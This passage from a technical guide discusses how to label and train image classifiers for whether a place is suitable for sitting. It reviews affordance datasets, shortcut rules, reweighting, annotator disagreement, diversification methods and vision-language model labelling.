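| Class name, the object's appearance and the whole picture | 0.428 |
| The same, plus neighbouring objects (best model) | 0.461 |
| Best model without the object's appearance | 0.424 |
| Best model without the class name | 0.341 |

The lookup can only output "suitable" or "never", so it misses every exception and cannot score above 2/7, or 0.286. Its score of 0.281 means it was right about nearly all the ordinary cases. The lookup would score much higher if the measure were simply the share of objects classified correctly. Mur-Labadia and Martinez-Cantin (2021), in *Bayesian deep learning of affordances from RGB images*, found that 48.3% of the training objects were suitable for sitting, 37.6% were never suitable and 14.0% were exceptions. A program given only the class could therefore be right about 86% of the objects while missing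 every exception, such as a broken or occupied chair.

Using "chair" to mean "seat" therefore works for most objects, but the errors are systematic. About 77% of the objects in the listed classes are suitable, and a network that uses only the class will accept the unsuitable ones too. To do better, it has to use cues that distinguish suitable chairs from unsuitable ones.

The best model did this only to a limited extent. Even if it made no mistakes on the ordinary cases, its score implies that it identified the right exception about a quarter of the time, averaged over the five kinds. Removing the class name reduced its performance far more than removing the object's appearance, so it still depended heavily on the object's name. When the programs had to find the objects themselves, the best model's score fell to 0.162 and the lookup's to 0.098.

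Mur-Labadia and Martinez-Cantin report a score of 0.82 over the seven relations for a later network. This may not be the same measure, because they also write that the network sometimes confused the kinds of exception, which would greatly lower an average over relations. If 0.82 is instead the share of all objects classified correctly, it is slightly below the 86% achievable using the class alone.

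The labels in ADE-Affordance contain errors. A green object stays labelled suitable unless an annotator notices a problem, so an overlooked crack or sign produces a false positive. Only one person checked each training picture, although three checked each test picture because the judgements are partly subjective. Annotators chose one reason per exception, so if a chair is both broken and reserved, the label may record only that it is broken. The absence of "forbidden" is therefore not evidence that sitting is allowed.

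Even so, the reasons make these labels unusually useful, because a designer can turn "no longer works" and "something is in the way" into a label for whether sitting is possible, "dangerous" into one for safety, and the two social reasons into one for permission. For each exception, she should leave the other labels blank, since the annotators did not record them. None of the five reasons covers discomfort.

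### Marked regions

Fouhey, Wang and Gupta (2015) argue in *In Defense of the Direct Perception of Affordances* that existing object labels cannot simply be converted into labels for sitting, partly because an outline of a sofa does not show which part people sit on. They instead computed sittable regions by fitting a body to depth measurements. These labels record only where a body could physically sit, and networks trained on them classified stoves and sinks as sittable.

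People can mark the regions instead. In *Predicting Functional Regions of Objects*, Desai and Ramanan used four-sided shapes to mark the seat and backrest of chairs and sofas, and the regions people use on bicycles, bottles and televisions. They took 300 pictures of each kind of object, leaving out pictures in which other things hid much of the object. A program's answer counted as correct if each predicted region had an intersection over union of at least 50% with the marked one. The best methods, from 2013, succeeded on about 15% of chairs and 40% of sofas, even though they received the object's class and position.

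One comparison method predicted regions from their usual position within the object's bounding box, without using the picture's contents. It succeeded on 28% of sofas and 2% of chairs. Sofas look much alike from the front, so success on sofas could come partly from the usual position of seats. A high score for region prediction is therefore weak evidence that a program recognises what can support a body.

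These labels also assume that the object is a seat. An annotator given a picture of a chair marks its seat, and may do so even if the seat is wet or a chair leg is cracked. Garden walls never appear because the collection starts from named classes. To use region labels for a functional category, the designer would have to show annotators the whole scene and ask them to mark every surface that meets her definition, if there are any.

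Marking regions by hand takes time, and the results are often incomplete or inaccurate. *Visual Affordances* (Apicella, Xompero and Cavallaro, 2025), a survey of datasets for robots, shows hand-marked pictures in which annotators skipped small or cluttered objects, left holes in the regions or drew inaccurate boundaries. In some datasets, annotators only click on a point, and a program blurs it into a region that can spill over the edge of the object. If training treats every unmarked pixel as unsuitable, a skipped bench in the background becomes a negative example.

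Programs can mark far more regions than people can. *Affogato* (2025) describes 750,000 labels for the uses of 150,000 three-dimensional objects. Several large pretrained models produced the labels automatically, and people verified a test set of 5,000. Researchers can use the verified set to measure errors that the automatic procedure makes repeatedly, which more automatic labels would only reproduce.

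### The best seat in the picture

Annotators can also compare the objects in a scene. In *What Object Should I Use?*, Sawatzky, Souri and colleagues (2019) built COCO-Tasks, a dataset of the objects people would prefer for each of 14 tasks, including sitting comfortably. For each task, five trained annotators saw 4,500 pictures with the outlined objects highlighted, and could choose one object, several or none. An object counted as preferred if most of the annotators chose it.

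The objects that annotators preferred for sitting comfortably came from 12 classes. The pictures contained 31,392 objects from these classes, but annotators preferred only 9,870 (31%). Two annotators agreed about an object with a probability of 0.938. Annotators chose both beds in one picture and preferred a comfortable chair to a bed and a stool in another. They also chose a real toilet over its reflection in a mirror.

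These labels record a preference among the available objects, so the other 69% are not necessarily unsuitable. The same stool could be positive in a bare room and negative beside an armchair. Sawatzky and colleagues trained their model to treat every unchosen object as a negative example, which is correct for their task but would teach a "sittable" classifier to reject many good seats. A designer could avoid this by using the choices only as comparisons, training the network to score the armchair above the stool without requiring it to reject either. That would suit a graded label for comfort, but the labels would still omit walls and steps because annotators could choose only from COCO's 80 object classes.

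### Recorded behaviour

Labels for use can come from observing where people actually sit, so nobody has to judge from a picture whether sitting is possible there. For *SceneGrok*, Savva, Chang and colleagues scanned 14 real places in 3D and tracked the people who used them. A volunteer marked when each person was sitting, reading, using a computer or doing something else. The recordings included 54 minutes of sitting.

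For each moment, a program found the surfaces within 30 centimetres of the person's joints. A classifier then learned to distinguish the surroundings of someone sitting from those of someone doing something else. To predict seats in a new room, the program tried recorded poses at many positions and calculated how likely sitting was at each.

To test the predictions, three volunteers drew the areas where an adult could plausibly perform each action if nothing in the room moved. Across all the actions, the best version scored 52.2% on F1, which is high only if a program finds most of the correct places and makes few false predictions. A simpler version that only checked for a surface near each joint scored 36.4%.

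The program wrongly predicted sitting on a chair that had a keyboard on it. Savva and colleagues explain that they had no negative examples of blocked seats, since their negatives came from moments when people were doing other things. The program could not learn from recordings of people using clear chairs that a keyboard makes a chair unusable.

The opposite problem arises if the designer treats every unused place as a negative example. Let s(x) be the probability that a person could sit on a place that looks like x, and u(x) the probability that somebody does sit there during the recording if they can. If the tracking is perfect, the probability of a positive label is

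P(someone sat | x) = s(x) · u(x).

The output of a network trained with cross-entropy approaches this product, so the network learns where people usually sit. In an invented example, a camera records 100 armchairs, 100 garden walls and 100 waste bins beside armchairs. People could sit on all the armchairs and walls but on none of the bins. Because the tracking is imprecise, the program records a few people who sat in armchairs as sitting on the bins.

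| Place | A person can sit there | Program records a sitting | Best output if unused means "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armchairs | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Garden walls | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Waste bins | 0 | 6 | 0.06 |

At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the network rejects every wall. Lowering the cut-off to 0.04 would make it accept the walls, but also the bins. The problem comes more from unequal use than from low use. If people had sat on 30% of the armchairs and 30% of the walls, any cut-off between 0.06 and 0.30 would separate both from the bins.

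Longer recording helps only if people sometimes use the neglected seats, because a good wall that nobody visits would never be labeled. If the chance that someone sits on a particular wall is 1% each day, the chance of seeing this at least once in n days is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 26% after 30 days and 97% after a year. False recordings also accumulate, so the designer would have to check the footage or require repeated sittings.

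*Learning Action Maps of Large Environments via First-Person Vision* (Rhinehart and Kitani, 2016) used sparse action labels from four office floors and a home. A person wearing a camera explored between 16 and 75% of the floor area, but only 1 to 4% of it had any recorded action. Rhinehart and Kitani divided the floor into cells and gave unexplored cells no weight in training. Explored cells with no recorded action counted as zeros, each with a small weight because there were so many. As a result, if the camera passed a chair that nobody used, that chair's cell counted as weak evidence that people don't sit there.

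The method filled in the gaps using places that were nearby, contained similar objects or belonged to similar scenes. Combining the recordings from all five places raised a weighted F1 score from 0.69 to 0.82 on one office floor, but left the home's score at 0.62. The method can transfer the label "sitting" from a used chair to an unused one. It is less likely to transfer that label to a wall, because it compares places using object and scene classifiers, whose outputs for a wall and a chair differ.

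In *EGO-TOPO*, Nagarajan, Li and colleagues (2020) instead linked places where people did similar things. Each short clip in their kitchen videos shows only one of the actions a place allows. Their program grouped the clips by place, then linked places in different kitchens if people performed similar actions with similar objects there. For example, it might link a rubbish bin in one kitchen to a waste disposal unit in another. It then labelled each place with every action recorded anywhere in its linked group, which made the labels more complete.

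For seating, this could link a wall to a bench, but only after somebody had used the wall in a similar way. A mistaken link would also spread a false positive to the whole group. Where no one in the group had performed an action, the training label stayed at zero, so linking reduced the bias but did not remove it.

The safest approach is to leave unused places unlabelled and collect negatives separately, for example by asking annotators to inspect the places. Some seats are unused because people can't or don't want to sit in them. If twenty people look for a seat in a crowded waiting room and all avoid the same empty chair, it is probably dirty, broken or reserved. But without a record of who wanted to sit and what else was free, the designer cannot tell such a chair from one that nobody needed.

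A record of someone sitting in a place shows that it supported that person at that time, but not that it would support a heavier person or that sitting there was safe or allowed, since people also sit on kerbs and on the steps of monuments. How long the person stayed is some evidence of comfort, although someone may stay on a hard bench while waiting for a late bus.

### Relabelling by function

Recordings cover few places, and lists of classes tend to reflect the homes of the people who write them. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) relabelled the Dollar Street collection by what its objects are for. Dollar Street contains 38,479 pictures from homes in 63 countries, with monthly household incomes from about $27 to $19,671. Its organisers sorted the pictures into topics such as "bed" and "stove". A picture under "bed" may show a straw mat, which serves the same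 purpose.

The researchers left out 21 subjective topics and used the remaining 270. Language models, including some that also accept images, did much of the relabelling.

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Describe the function of each topic, such as "provides a place to sleep" | GPT-4o |
| Write a caption for each picture | LLaVA |
| Find the object in the caption that serves the function | GPT-4 |
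| Replace 1,458 missing or wrong object names | The researchers |
| Judge whether descriptions fit a sample of pictures | 21 people in seven countries |
| Compare the new object names with the original topics | GPT-4o |

On average, the new name did not match the original topic for 38.25% of the pictures in a topic. A mismatch does not mean that the Dollar Street topic is wrong, because a straw mat can be somebody's bed. Some mismatches may also come from mistakes in the captions, the extracted names or the final comparison. The 21 participants accepted the function descriptions in 90% of cases, but they did not judge the object names, so their answers do not support the 38.25% figure.

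Nwatu and colleagues built an atlas of 46 functions and 288 objects from these labels, and found at least one published source for each of its 367 pairings of a function with an object. The objects listed for seating include mats, bean bags and rocking chairs. They checked the class lists of seven widely used datasets, and only Open Images had a class for mats. A designer who started from ImageNet's classes would therefore miss mats, which are ordinary seating in many homes.

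The researchers also tested whether describing these objects' functions helps existing networks find them. For each topic, they used CLIP to rank all the pictures by how well they matched either the topic's name or its function. They then measured recall, the share of the topic's N pictures that appeared in the top N. With topic names, recall was generally higher for richer households. Using functions instead reduced the gap between the richer and poorer halves by a median of six percentage points. With SigLIP 2, a newer network, the reduction was 11 points.

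Overall recall also fell, however. A gap can shrink while both groups do worse. If recall fell from 70% to 58% for one group and from 50% to 44% for the other, the gap would narrow from 20 points to 14. Function descriptions retrieved some stoves and couches that the names had missed, but they also caused new errors. For example, CLIP retrieved pictures of utensils for "an object that cleans dishes and utensils". Prompts that gave both the name and the function improved recall for poorer households and slightly reduced it for richer ones.

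These experiments show that a name can exclude objects with the same use. They changed only the text given to networks that were already trained, so they do not show how well a classifier trained on the new labels would perform. Each function description also covers a whole topic, so a torn mat gets the same description as an intact one. The descriptions usually give an object's main purpose, so they would leave a doorstep out of seating even if people also sit on it. Relabelling by function is therefore most useful for extending the list of seating classes before annotators look for exceptions.

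A language model can label individual pictures too. Siva and colleagues gave a model a cropped picture of an object and the name of one use, and asked whether the object clearly supported that use. This method can distinguish a broken chair from an intact one if the damage is visible. But cropping removes context, such as traffic beside a kerb or a "reserved" sign behind a bench, so a designer who wants the labels to account for safety or permission should supply the whole scene.

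### Matching the source to the intended concept

The choice of source depends on whether "suitable" means possible, safe, comfortable or permitted. The table rates each source as its creators used it.

| Source | Possible | Safe | Comfortable | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object class plus exceptions | good | good | poor | good |
| Marked seats and backrests | assumed | poor | limited | poor |
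| Preferred objects | limited | poor | good | poor |
| Recorded sitting | good for used places | poor | limited | limited |
| Relabelling by function | typical use only | poor | poor | poor |
| Simulated sitting | good for shape | poor | poor | poor |

Classes with exceptions are the best starting point for the earlier definition, in which an adult can sit down immediately and stay for five minutes without injury or damage. The designer would need to add walls, steps and mats to the list of classes, and ask separately whether sitting is possible and whether it is safe. She could use records of people sitting to find seats the list had missed, and simulation to propose others for annotators to check.

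She should also keep labels from different sources separate. A stove may pass a sitting simulation even though an annotator marks it as dangerous, and a stool may get a negative preference label even though someone used it all afternoon. If she merged the labels, the category the network learned would depend on how many came from each source.

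## Building a training set that only the functional rule fits

Only the functional rule fits a training set if every rival rule, such as "accept chairs", gets enough of the labels wrong to raise the loss noticeably. The rules disagree mostly on unusual pictures, so the designer has to decide how to label unusual cases before collecting the data.

### Writing the specification

The earlier definition specifies the body (an average adult) and the task (sitting down at once without moving anything and staying for five minutes without injury or damage). Apicella and colleagues argue that a definition for robots must specify both, as well as the object and the region of contact, because otherwise too many answers are possible. For example, a gripper that opens 2.5 centimetres can hold a 5-centimetre cup only by its rim, while one that opens 5.5 centimetres can also hold its side.

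The designer still has to choose whether to label photographs, objects or surfaces. If annotators label whole photographs, a living room with one good sofa and three broken chairs is "sittable", and the network can learn to recognise living rooms instead of places to sit. If they label whole objects, a single label cannot show that a wall with spikes along half its length is sittable only on the other half. Outlining each usable surface takes longer but avoids both problems, and a program can derive labels for objects and photographs from the outlines.

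Taken literally, the definition also covers any clean, dry floor, which would make nearly every indoor photograph a positive example. A minimum height would exclude floors, but it would also exclude the mats that many households use as seats. The specification therefore needs explicit rulings on cases like these.

| Case | Can an adult sit there under the definition? | Reason or further label |
|---|---|---|
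| Doll's chair | no | too small for an adult |
| Photograph of a bench on a wall | no | there is no bench at that place |
| Step wet with rain | yes | label it uncomfortable |
| Step covered in ice | no | risk of injury |
| Seat with a person in it | no | someone would have to move |
| Free half of an occupied bench | yes | outline only the free half |
| Seat with a coat on its armrest | yes | label it as probably reserved |
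| Mat laid out for sitting | yes | the mat marks a place to sit |
| Bare floor | no | excluded by convention |
| Close-up of a chair with no sign of its size | undecidable | it may be a doll's chair |

Another designer might reasonably reject the wet step, but then all her annotators should reject it. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) uses similar rulings to check labels automatically. It replaces a general instruction to a model with a separate definition for each label, including what to exclude. A "book", for instance, must be a physical object, so a screen showing pages does not count. Chairs and benches are easy to confuse, so it puts both labels in one prompt.

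Few people can list all the hard cases in advance. For *Agile Deliberation* (2025), Wang, Stretcu and colleagues interviewed five professional content moderators, who usually start with typical images, then look for borderline ones and revise their definitions. The researchers also watched volunteers search for borderline images on their own. The volunteers made 7.3 searches on average and often kept looking for the same kind of borderline case, such as healthy food served with fried food. A designer should therefore label a few hundred varied pictures herself before she instructs anyone else. Whenever she changes a ruling, she should recheck her earlier labels, because even experts label inconsistently while their idea of a concept is still changing.

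### Choosing pictures that break each rival rule

The designer needs both pictures that each rival rule wrongly rejects and pictures that it wrongly accepts. With only one kind, the network can fit the labels by learning a modified version of the rival rule. For example, if she added walls but no broken chairs, the rule "accept chairs and walls" would fit every label.

| Rival rule | Sittable things it rejects | Unsittable things it accepts |
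|---|---|---|
| Accept chairs | low wall, tree trunk | chair without a seat, doll's chair |
| Accept furniture | boulder, broad step | bookcase, floor lamp |
| Accept anything with a backrest | stool, low wall | bench covered in spikes |
| Accept flat surfaces at knee height | saddle-shaped stool | clipped hedge, hot stove |
| Accept indoor scenes | park bench | empty corridor |
| Accept places where someone is sitting | empty bench | fully occupied bench |

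The most informative examples are pairs of pictures that differ only in the property that decides the label. The designer can photograph a chair, remove its seat and photograph it again from the same position. The background, the lighting and the chair's style then cannot explain the difference in labels. There is some evidence that such near misses help in training. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), which tests whether models can find unusual uses for objects, reports that training helped most when it included wrong answers that were hard to tell from right ones.

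Where she can't photograph a pair, she can edit one picture to make the other, but editing programs leave traces. If all the edited pictures showed unsittable objects, the network could learn to detect the editing. She should therefore make a similar-sized edit to the picture of the sittable object that leaves it sittable, such as changing the colour of its cushion.

She also has to address the rival rules together, since removing one shortcut can strengthen another. Six yes-or-no cues and the label give 128 combinations, so 50 pictures of each would be 6,400. Some combinations hardly exist, and she doesn't have to cover them all at once. She can start by making each cue about equally common among sittable and unsittable things, then add pictures of the combinations that the trained network gets wrong.

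### What the rare cases cost

In the earlier collection of 10,000 photographs, only 40 showed chairs that nobody could sit on, and 60 showed other things that people could sit on. The table shows how adding such pictures changes the reward for recognising chairs, if the designer finds the pictures by looking through ordinary photographs, of which 0.4% show an unsittable chair.

| Pictures in each rare group | Pictures in each common group | Photographs to look through | Share of the possible reduction in loss achieved by recognising chairs |
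|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | 4,950 | 10,000 | 92% |
| 500 | 4,950 | 125,000 | 56% |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 625,000 | 0% |

When all four groups are the same size, knowing whether something is a chair does not help predict the label. Searching the web for "broken chair" would be much quicker than looking through 625,000 photographs, but the results might come mostly from repair shops and rubbish tips, which would introduce a new shortcut. Showing the network the same 40 pictures repeatedly is also a poor substitute, because it can memorise them. A shortage of rare pictures probably also explains the accuracy that Li and colleagues lost when they balanced both shortcuts in UrbanCars.

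Enrichment has a side effect. The network's probabilities match the training set, where half of all chairs are now unsittable, so it will be too suspicious of chairs in ordinary use. The designer can correct this if she trains the network to predict the four groups instead of just "sittable" or "not sittable". Write q(c|x) for the probability it gives to group c. The corrected probability is

q′(c|x) = w_c q(c|x) / Σ w_k q(k|x), summed over the four groups k,

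where w_c is the group's share of pictures in ordinary use divided by its share in training. Adding the corrected probabilities of the two sittable groups gives the probability that a person can sit there.

Suppose a chair has a mark on one leg that might be a crack, and the network gives 0.2 to "sittable chair" and 0.8 to "unsittable chair". Sittable chairs make up 49.5% of ordinary photographs and 25% of the training set, so their weight is 49.5/25, or 1.98. Unsittable chairs make up 0.4% and 25%, so their weight is 0.016. The corrected probability that the chair is sittable is (0.2 × 1.98)/(0.2 × 1.98 + 0.8 × 0.016), or 0.97. The mark is evidence that the chair is unsittable, but sittable chairs are so much more common that this one is probably sittable.

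Whether the designer should accept the chair depends on how bad each error is. If accepting an unsittable chair is a hundred times as bad as rejecting a sittable one, she should accept only chairs with a probability of being sittable above 0.99, so she should reject this one.

She should apply the weights after training, because applying them to the loss during training would restore the original proportions, and recognising chairs would again achieve 92% of the possible reduction. The correction also assumes that each group contains the same kinds of picture in training as in use, and that she knows how common the groups are. A random sample of 1,000 ordinary photographs would contain only about four unsittable chairs, too few to estimate their frequency reliably.

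### When annotators disagree

Suppose six of ten annotators accept a narrow wall and four reject it. They may be applying different rules or have different preferences, or the photograph may not show how wide the wall is. The designer can often find out which explanation is right by changing one thing at a time.

If the annotators agree once she adds a minimum width to the instructions, the original rule was unclear. She should enforce the new rule and relabel similar pictures, because the majority answer would depend on who happened to do the labelling. She should also check whether tall annotators accept high walls that short ones reject, which would mean they are judging by their own bodies rather than the one in the specification.

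If annotators agree only after seeing a second photograph with a ruler in it, the first lacked the information they needed, and its label should be "undecidable from this image". Without this option, annotators have to guess. If they split 6–4, the network learns a probability of 0.6, which reflects their guesses rather than the chance that a person could sit there. A designer who took the photograph may know the answer and should record it alongside the "undecidable" label. The recorded answers can show how often the objects in such pictures are sittable, and the label lets the finished system request another view.

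Some disagreement remains even with clearer rules and better photographs. People differ about whether a stone ledge is comfortable, and the share who find it comfortable is useful information, so the designer can use that share as the training label. Training with cross-entropy then teaches the network to output it. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the share, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points when the true share is 60%.

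### Classifiers that agree on the labels and disagree elsewhere

Even a careful designer will miss some rival rules. The designer can find some of them by training several classifiers that all fit the labels but disagree on some unlabelled pictures, and then looking at those pictures.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this with a method called DivDis. It uses one network with two or more final layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. Training minimises

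Σ L(f_i) + λ₁ Σ I(f_i; f_j) + λ₂ Σ R(f_i),

where the first and last sums run over the heads and the middle one runs over pairs of different heads. L is the cross-entropy of head f_i on the labelled pictures. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers to the unlabelled pictures, which is zero if knowing one answer is no help in predicting the other. R discourages a head from giving nearly all the unlabelled pictures the same answer, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. The researchers aim for independent answers because a head that always contradicted another would be using the same cue in reverse.

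A person then labels the pictures on which the heads differ most (16 by default) and keeps the head that classifies the most pictures correctly. If one head had learned "chair" and another "sittable", garden walls and broken chairs would be among the first pictures the person saw.

Lee and Yao's team tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, in which every training picture of a waterbird had a water background and every landbird a land background. They measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background had the lowest accuracy. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. Choosing the better network of the ordinary pair raised its score only to 36.0%, so most of the gain came from training the heads to differ. With 4 labels from the new pictures, DivDis also did better than two other methods with 128.

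It did much worse on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%. A rival method reached 81.1% when its designers could use group labels to adjust it, but only 40.6% without them.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train one classifier normally and then a second that fits the same labels while contradicting the first on unlabelled pictures. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two give to "sittable", the added penalty for each unlabelled picture is

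−ln( p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ),

which is small when one is confident of "yes" and the other of "no". This method is called D-BAT.

Both methods depend heavily on the unlabelled pictures. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied the share of these pictures for which the shortcut gives the right answer. D-BAT worked best when that share was zero and DivDis when it was one half. Accuracy dropped by up to 30 percentage points at other shares, and approached the level of random guessing as the share neared 100%. Ordinary photographs of furnished rooms, where the chair rule is right 99% of the time, would therefore be a poor choice for the designer. She needs an unlabelled collection with many walls, steps and odd chairs, but she need not know which pictures show them.

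Using the second-best network design or pretraining method instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training more than two classifiers did not make up for the loss. Benoit and colleagues also prove that, for n unlabelled pictures, there can be 2n − 1 classifiers that all fit the training labels and differ from one another on at least half of the pictures, yet do no better than guessing. Disagreement alone therefore does not guarantee that any of the classifiers has learned the intended concept.

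Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, try to reduce the dependence on the unlabelled collection. The user sets a minimum share of pictures on which the two concepts should disagree. ACE then selects that share from the pictures where the heads already differ most, and trains the heads to be more confident in their opposite answers on those pictures only. Across six datasets, ACE did better than DivDis and D-BAT when the minimum was at or just below the true share, but poorly when it was too high. The researchers estimate the share using a threshold that they call somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that the heads may learn to differ over irrelevant features. For example, one head might accept seats in sunlight and the other seats in shade.

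The claims for ACE come partly from Aligned AI, a company with an interest in the method. It helped to fund the study and employs two of the researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, and the paper describes the method as "patent pending". An earlier post by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman on the company's website demonstrates the idea with photographs of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. An ordinary classifier learned to tell them apart by brightness. The company's program found a second rule, and the two pictures on which the rules differed most were enough to show that this rule was based on the tanks. The post includes an invitation to test the product but no accuracy figures or technical details. Aligned AI did not produce the evidence for DivDis and D-BAT or Benoit and colleagues' critical study.

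Given these limits, the designer will probably gain more by using the heads' disagreements to decide which pictures to label next than by choosing one head as the finished classifier. She should also label a random sample, because both heads may make the same mistake. If both reject mats, for example, no mats will appear among the pictures on which they disagree.

### Giving the definition to a vision-language model

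A designer could also skip training and give a vision-language model her written specification along with each picture. She could then add a new ruling by writing a sentence, without relabelling any pictures.

*Agile Deliberation* tests this approach. A person starts with a short description of a concept, and a language model divides it into things to include and exclude. The system then gives the person groups of borderline images to label, each group about one unclear point, such as how much creamy sauce a healthy salad may have. After each group, a language model writes several revised definitions, and the system keeps the one whose resulting labels best match all of the person's labels so far, as measured by F1.

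Nine people each used this system in one session and revised a definition by hand in another. The concepts were healthy food and "paid to play", meaning images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Afterwards, each person labelled 200 new images according to their own understanding of the concept.

| Concept and method | F1 with the short description | F1 with an automatically expanded definition | F1 after the person's revisions |
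|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, with the system | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, with the system | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Revising the definition helped in three of the four conditions. The short description of healthy food scored 0.48 for one group of people and 0.82 for the other because their members drew the boundary differently, so the same words can fit one person's concept well and another's badly. Each condition had only four or five people, so the system's advantage over revision by hand is uncertain. The final definitions also left many errors. With the system's definitions of healthy food, the person would have accepted only 44% of the images that the model accepted.

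A model may find it hard to apply rulings that depend on how an object is being used. *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness* (2026) tested whether models could tell free chairs from chairs reserved with a coat, backpack or laptop. GPT-4o was right every time for most arrangements, but only 7% of the time when the backpack hung from the chair and the laptop was in a different position. That figure comes from 100 tests of one arrangement, so it shows that such failures occur but not how common they are.

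In *STATUS Bench* (2025), models judged an object's position or orientation more easily than its functional state, even after further training. Gundawar and colleagues found that models almost always failed on simulated tasks that were impossible because the objects were the wrong size, so models may also struggle to recognise dolls' chairs. Much of this evidence concerns models from 2024 and 2025, so a designer should test her own hard cases on a current model.

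One direct comparison favours training on labels. *CRAFT* (Chen, Lin and Aakur, 2025) gave programs five pictures and an action, such as cutting, and had them choose the object that allowed it. A network trained on labelled examples was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 46.4% for the best method that combined a language model's suggestions with CLIP. However, that method used an old version of CLIP. The labels also apply to whole classes of object, and a program given the true object names scored 100%, so the test cannot show whether either approach would reject a knife without a blade.

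The two approaches also work well together. A vision-language model can use the specification to label a large collection of pictures, and the designer can train a smaller classifier on those labels. The classifier will learn any mistake the model makes consistently, so people need to check a sample from each of the four groups, as well as pictures on which the model and classifier disagree.

### A test with new places, customs and objects

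If the designer divides her pictures at random, the same garden wall may appear in both the training set and the test. She should instead reserve whole places, countries and types of object for the test. For example, she might train on chairs, walls and steps from ten countries, then test on tree trunks and floor mats and on pictures from five other countries. If all the mats came from the new countries, she could not tell whether the mats or the surroundings caused a failure, so the test also needs mats from familiar countries and chairs from new ones.

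Annotators who know a place should decide what its customs allow, since sitting on a monument's steps may be allowed at one site and forbidden at another. The test should also vary the sitter. *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes questions whose answers depend on culture or on the person. For example, a pushchair provides a seat for an infant but not for an adult. The questions replace object names with "this object" so that models cannot answer from the name. On the questions about differences between people, the best of 17 models answered 12% completely correctly, while human scores ranged from 76 to 82%. The gap overstates the models' weakness because the question writers kept revising questions until a model failed, but the design is useful for testing a specification written for a particular body.

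The designer should report the results for each group of pictures, because good results on kitchen chairs can hide failures on mats. A small group's score can be low by chance. If a classifier is 90% accurate on each of 20 groups of 50 pictures, its lowest group score will typically be about 82%. For pairs that differ only in the deciding property, she should count a pair as correct only if the classifier gets both pictures right. A classifier that ignored the missing seat would label about half of the pictures correctly but would get no pairs right.
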